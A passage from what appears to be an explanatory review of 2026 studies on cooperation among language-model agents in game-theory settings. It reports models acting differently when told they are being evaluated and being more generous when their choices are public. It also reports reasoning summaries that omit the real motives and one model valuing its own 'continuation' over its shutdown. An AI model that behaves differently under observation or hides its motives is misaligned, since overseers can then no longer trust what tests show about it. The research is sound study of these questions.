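A third change hid information about the other agents' revenue and removed each agent's earlier private notes. GPT-4.1-mini's output more than doubled, perhaps because the agents had less reason to compare themselves with others. But Claude Sonnet 4's output fell by 15%, which suggests its agents had used this information to coordinate.

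### Adding a cooperative agent to a group

A principal can rarely instruct or train everyone else's agents. *You Only Align Once* (Hsing, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) tested whether one cooperative agent could persuade the rest of its team. In its version of the Prisoner's Dilemma, two teams of five play ten rounds. Each team gets 3 if both cooperate and loses 3 if both defect. If only one defects, it gains 6 and the other loses 6. The stakes rise in three of the rounds, reaching ten times the normal amount in the last of them. Before each choice, the members of a team speak in turn and then vote.

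Researchers trained Qwen3-14B, a small open model, on examples from 10,000 games played by a larger model, Kimi-K2. In these examples, Kimi-K2 cooperated and gave a principled argument for doing so. Teams of five Qwen3-14B agents cooperated in 24.8% of rounds when none had this training, 62.2% when one did, and 95.6% when all five did. Training the same model on general reasoning problems had almost no effect, so the content of the examples mattered.

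One trained agent adds both a reliable vote and an argument for cooperation. To separate these effects, Hsing and colleagues let the trained agent announce its vote but not explain it. The cooperation rate was then 38%, so about two-thirds of the original increase had come from the arguments. When they replaced the trained agent after a team had settled into cooperation, the rate fell from 93% to 64%. The remaining agents may have kept cooperating because they accepted its reasoning, or because they could still see the earlier results and continued the pattern.

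The effect depended heavily on the situation. In one story about a trade war, adding a trained agent raised cooperation from 32% to 36% in five-agent teams and from 40% to 98% in ten-agent teams. Hsing and colleagues think larger teams help because each argument reaches more listeners, who may then repeat it.

Persuasion was also much weaker when agents met in pairs. The researchers placed 100 agents in Sugarscape, a simulated world where agents must trade sugar and spice to survive. Ordinary agents completed 35% of their trades with one another when there were no trained cooperative agents, and 38% when trained agents made up half the population. The delivery firms' agents would be in a similar position if they usually dealt with one rival at a time.

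Training every agent had a much larger effect and largely overrode the agents' instructions. When Hsing and colleagues told all 100 agents to exploit others, those running on the trained model still completed 91.5% of trades, compared with 21.6% for those on the untrained model, and ended up with about three times as much wealth.

An uncooperative agent can spread its habits too, as Vaid's cheating agents did. One agent trained to argue for defection reduced cooperation in teams of another small model from 62% to 13%. The cooperative agent's training examples excluded arguments for retaliation, so it learned to favour cooperation however the other team behaved. A team that follows its advice against a determined defector will lose 60 points in the last round alone. Hsing and colleagues judged success partly by the two teams' combined payoff, but each team's principal would care about their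 own team's payoff.

### Making cooperation pay

Tewolde and colleagues told each agent to maximise its own points, rather than to care about others, and then changed the games so that a selfish agent could gain by cooperating. They tested Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Flash with and without explicit reasoning, GPT-4o and the small open model Qwen3-30B. Newer versions have since replaced the commercial models, and GPT-4o was already old at the time of the test.

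The four games were the Prisoner's Dilemma, the Traveler's Dilemma, a trust game and a game in which three players contribute to a common fund. In their Prisoner's Dilemma, the players get 2 each for mutual cooperation and 1 each for mutual defection, while a lone defector gets 3 and leaves the other with 0. Tewolde and colleagues tried the following changes:

- *Repetition*: the same players meet again with a probability of 80% after each round. If defecting once ends cooperation for good, it gains 1 now but loses 1 in each later round, of which there are four on average.
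- *Reputation*: the players change partners each round but can see how a new partner behaved before. In one version, they can also see how that partner's earlier partners had behaved.
- *Mediation*: the players can let a third party choose for them, according to a plan that everyone has seen. For example, the mediator might cooperate if both players use it and defect if only one does. Each then does at least as well by using the mediator as by choosing alone.
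- *Contracts*: the players agree on payments that depend on their actions. If a lone defector must pay the other player 2, the payoffs of 3 and 0 become 1 and 2, and cooperating is better whatever the other does.

For mediation and contracts, the agents had to write proposals themselves and vote on them. The researchers put the results on a scale where 0 is what the players would get if everyone defected and 1 is what they would get if everyone cooperated. They also simulated a population in which the better-scoring models gradually became more common:

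| | Average over all combinations of models | After better-scoring models had spread |
|---|---|---|
| **No change to the game** | 0.07 | 0.02 |
| **Repetition** | 0.59 | 0.99 |
| **Reputation, partner's own record** | 0.32 | not calculated |
| **Reputation, including earlier partners' records** | 0.23 | not calculated |
| **Mediation** | 0.70 | 1.00 |
| **Contracts** | 0.80 | 1.00 |

Contracts and mediation worked best in the mixed population, but repetition became as effective once models that used it badly were rare. Competition therefore helped cooperation under these mechanisms, whereas without them it drove out the agents that cooperated. In their written reasoning, the agents mostly cited their own payoffs, so they did not have to become more generous for cooperation to improve.

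Reputation was the least effective mechanism. Providing more information about past partners made it even less effective, and agents cooperated less with a partner that had just cooperated than with one that had no record. In theory, each mechanism can support full cooperation, but everyone defecting also remains an equilibrium under each, and the results show that agents don't necessarily find the cooperative one.

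The agents could usually write useful agreements for simple games. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, 81% of proposed contracts made cooperation at least as good as defection whatever the other player did. The trust game was harder, and most models' proposals succeeded only 50% to 67% of the time. In an open-ended setting, agents would also have to say what the contract covers, such as whether sending an outdated file counts as withholding records.

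Repetition may also work less well as agents accumulate a longer history. *CoopShift* (Liu, Du and colleagues, 2026) studied seven families of small open models at three stages: after initial training on text, after training on example answers, and after further training on preferences or rewards. Copies of each model played several social dilemmas for 200 rounds. Letting them see the last 40 rounds instead of the last 2 lowered cooperation by about 1 percentage point at the first stage, 8 at the second and 11 at the third.

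In one version of the Prisoner's Dilemma with 40 rounds visible, models at the first stage of training cooperated about 54% of the time at every payoff level tested, close to the 50% expected from random choice. After further training, they cooperated only 9% to 16% of the time. In several of the games, models at the later stages also responded more strongly when cooperating meant giving up more of their own payoff. These results are not enough to conclude that the later training made cooperative agents selfish, because the first-stage models may not have been choosing to cooperate.

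### Cooperating whatever the stakes

High rates of cooperation can be a bad sign if an agent would cooperate even when it helped nobody. *Cooperation Without Adaptation* (Huynh, Pham and colleagues, 2026) tested this with a game about avoiding a shared disaster. Six players start with 40 units each and can contribute 0, 2 or 4 in each of ten rounds. If their total contributions reach 120, they keep what they have left. Otherwise, they lose their remaining units with probability *p*.

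An equal share of the target is 20 units, which leaves each player with 20. If nobody contributes, each player can expect to keep 40(1 − *p*), where *p* is the risk. At a risk of 90%, this is 4 units, so contributing is much better for the group. At a risk of 10%, it is 36, so meeting the target leaves each player 16 units worse off on average. When the risk is zero, contributions achieve nothing.

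Huynh and colleagues tested GPT-5.6 Luna, Grok 4.20, Claude Haiku 4.5, Qwen3-235B and Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite. Four of the five contributed about an equal share at every risk above zero, and four also contributed at zero risk. The original prompt said that the group "must" reach the target and hinted at an equal split, but neutral wording made little difference. Telling the agents that only their own cash mattered reduced most of the contributions at zero risk, but only GPT-5.6 Luna then contributed little at low risk and an equal share at high risk.

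In separate questions, several models correctly identified whether meeting the target or contributing nothing would give a higher payoff on average. Their answers changed as the risk changed, but their contributions in the game stayed much the same. This is a serious problem for a designer who wants an agent to work out good actions from a utility function, because identifying the better choice did not lead the models to make it.

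Such failures can be hard to see in groups of identical agents. When all six players contributed an equal share, they reached the target exactly and looked well coordinated. In mixed groups, one model that stopped contributing in the last round could make everyone miss the target. Agents also kept contributing alongside scripted partners that never gave anything, even though no player could reach the target of 120 alone. *OpenSocialJax*, where agents had to discover the rules, avoids some of these problems, but most experiments on cooperation still use games whose best actions the researchers already know.

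### Why game results may not carry over

Cecilia Elena Tilli argues in the Cooperative AI Foundation's *Agent Properties for Safe Interactions* that toy games cannot provide robust evidence about how advanced agents will behave in the real world. Simple games leave out too much, and more complicated ones are harder to interpret because an agent may fail to cooperate because it reasons badly, not because it is unwilling.

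Language models are also sensitive to how researchers describe a game. The Prisoner's Dilemma probably appears many times in their training data, so an agent that has learned to say "cooperate" there may act differently in a less familiar setting, such as two firms exchanging delivery records. Adding one cooperative agent had very different effects in Hsing and colleagues' trade-war and computing stories, even though both had the same basic payoffs.

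Tilli's next objection is that current models don't pursue goals very strategically or consistently, so their apparent cooperation could come from incompetence, and a more capable successor might defect. The contributions at zero risk support this concern. But the objection applies unevenly to newer models, since those in the study by Tewolde and colleagues reliably defected in single games and often changed their behaviour when a contract made cooperation profitable.

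The models may also recognise that they are being tested. If an agent expects its behaviour in a test to affect what its developer does next, it has a reason to behave differently. Even without that reason, a language model may try to give the answer the scenario seems to call for. Toy games make this especially likely because they look unlike ordinary work.

Tilli suggests measuring narrower properties, such as whether an agent keeps a commitment when doing so becomes disadvantageous, how easily others can exploit it, and whether it dislikes seeing others do well. Researchers could test each property in many different situations, some of which agents would find harder to recognise as tests. They would also have to find out how each property affects what happens when agents interact. They could then use full games to check predictions about a group of agents whose properties they had already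 measured.

This approach would make it easier to tell incompetence from unwillingness, as Yadav and colleagues tried to do. But as Tilli acknowledges, if researchers leave out an important property or define it badly, their predictions may fail in precisely the situations they did not foresee.

### Regard for others or self-interest?

An agent that gives up some of its own reward to help another may value the other agent's welfare, or it may expect a favour in return. Perrault and Wilder (2026), in *Identity, Incentives, and Cooperative Behavior for AI*, propose ways to use agents' behaviour to tell these motives apart. The difference matters to a principal because an agent that helps only in return for favours is likely to stop when its partner can no longer return them.

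Their simulated setting pays agents "credits" for completing tasks and charges each one 10 credits a round to keep running. An agent whose balance falls below zero shuts down permanently. In each round, the agent chooses between packages of work that give different rewards to itself and another agent. The researchers then vary the situation in several ways:

1. They make the agent's choices public. If it becomes more generous, concern for its reputation is a likely reason.
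2. They replace credits with tasks that the other agent prefers. Such tasks are harder to save or spend on returning a favour, so giving them away is better evidence of regard for the other.
3. They describe the other agent in two ways that should make no practical difference, such as a "continuation" or a "fork" of the first agent with the same history. If the choice changes, a self-interested explanation becomes less plausible.
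4. They make the other agent more or less useful as a partner. If the choice stays the same, expected favours probably were not the reason for it.

Each comparison relies on an assumption. For instance, the first works only if making choices public does not also change how much the agent cares about its partner. Perrault and Wilder therefore recommend combining several comparisons.

Researchers tried the method on GPT Sol 5.6, GLM 5.3 and Claude Fable 5.1, which are newer than the models in most of these experiments, though GPT Sol and Claude Fable already have successors. GPT Sol valued credits for a continuation of itself, a fork of itself or an agent with similar goals as much as credits for itself, and valued credits for other agents less. It often accepted its own shutdown if this earned a continuation 10,000 extra credits, but almost never did so for a fork. The two descriptions differed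 only in the word "continuation" or "fork", so GPT Sol seems to have had some regard for an agent presented as its own future self. It was more generous to others when its choices were public, which suggests that it also acted out of self-interest.

GLM 5.3 showed a similar mixture. Claude Fable 5.1 valued nearly every other agent's credits as much as its own. The main exception was an agent that spent its spare credits on video games, and Fable was more willing to see that agent shut down than the others. Making Fable's choices public had little effect. Perrault and Wilder conclude that its cooperation mostly did not depend on expecting favours in return. Like an altruist, such an agent would share its records with a rival delivery firm that always withheld its own.

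All three models behaved differently when one sentence in the prompt said that they were in a repeated evaluation and that their score was the average number of credits they earned. GPT Sol and GLM became much less generous. Fable began to favour copies of itself, which was a reasonable way to raise the average if the copies were likely to do the same.

Most responses did not mention being tested. When the prompt did not mention an evaluation and choices were private, GLM referred to an evaluation or an artificial situation in 19% of responses and Fable in 4%. When the prompt said that it was an evaluation, the figures were only 46% and 29%. GPT Sol mentioned it in 4 of 400 responses across all conditions. If a model does not mention an evaluation, that is therefore poor evidence that it thinks the situation is real.

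The models' written reasoning was also an incomplete guide to their motives. GLM gave fewer preferred tasks to the agent that played video games, but often didn't mention the games in its reasoning. For GPT Sol and Fable, the researchers could see only summaries of the reasoning, which sometimes left out the reason for a change in behaviour.

Perrault and Wilder do not expect their results to predict what these models would do elsewhere, because small changes in a task's description can greatly alter the models' behaviour. They also do not know what credits mean to a model that cannot really spend them. They expect companies to build agents with steadier dispositions as the agents are given longer and more independent work. They suggest checking whether motives found in simple tests predict behaviour in more realistic ones.
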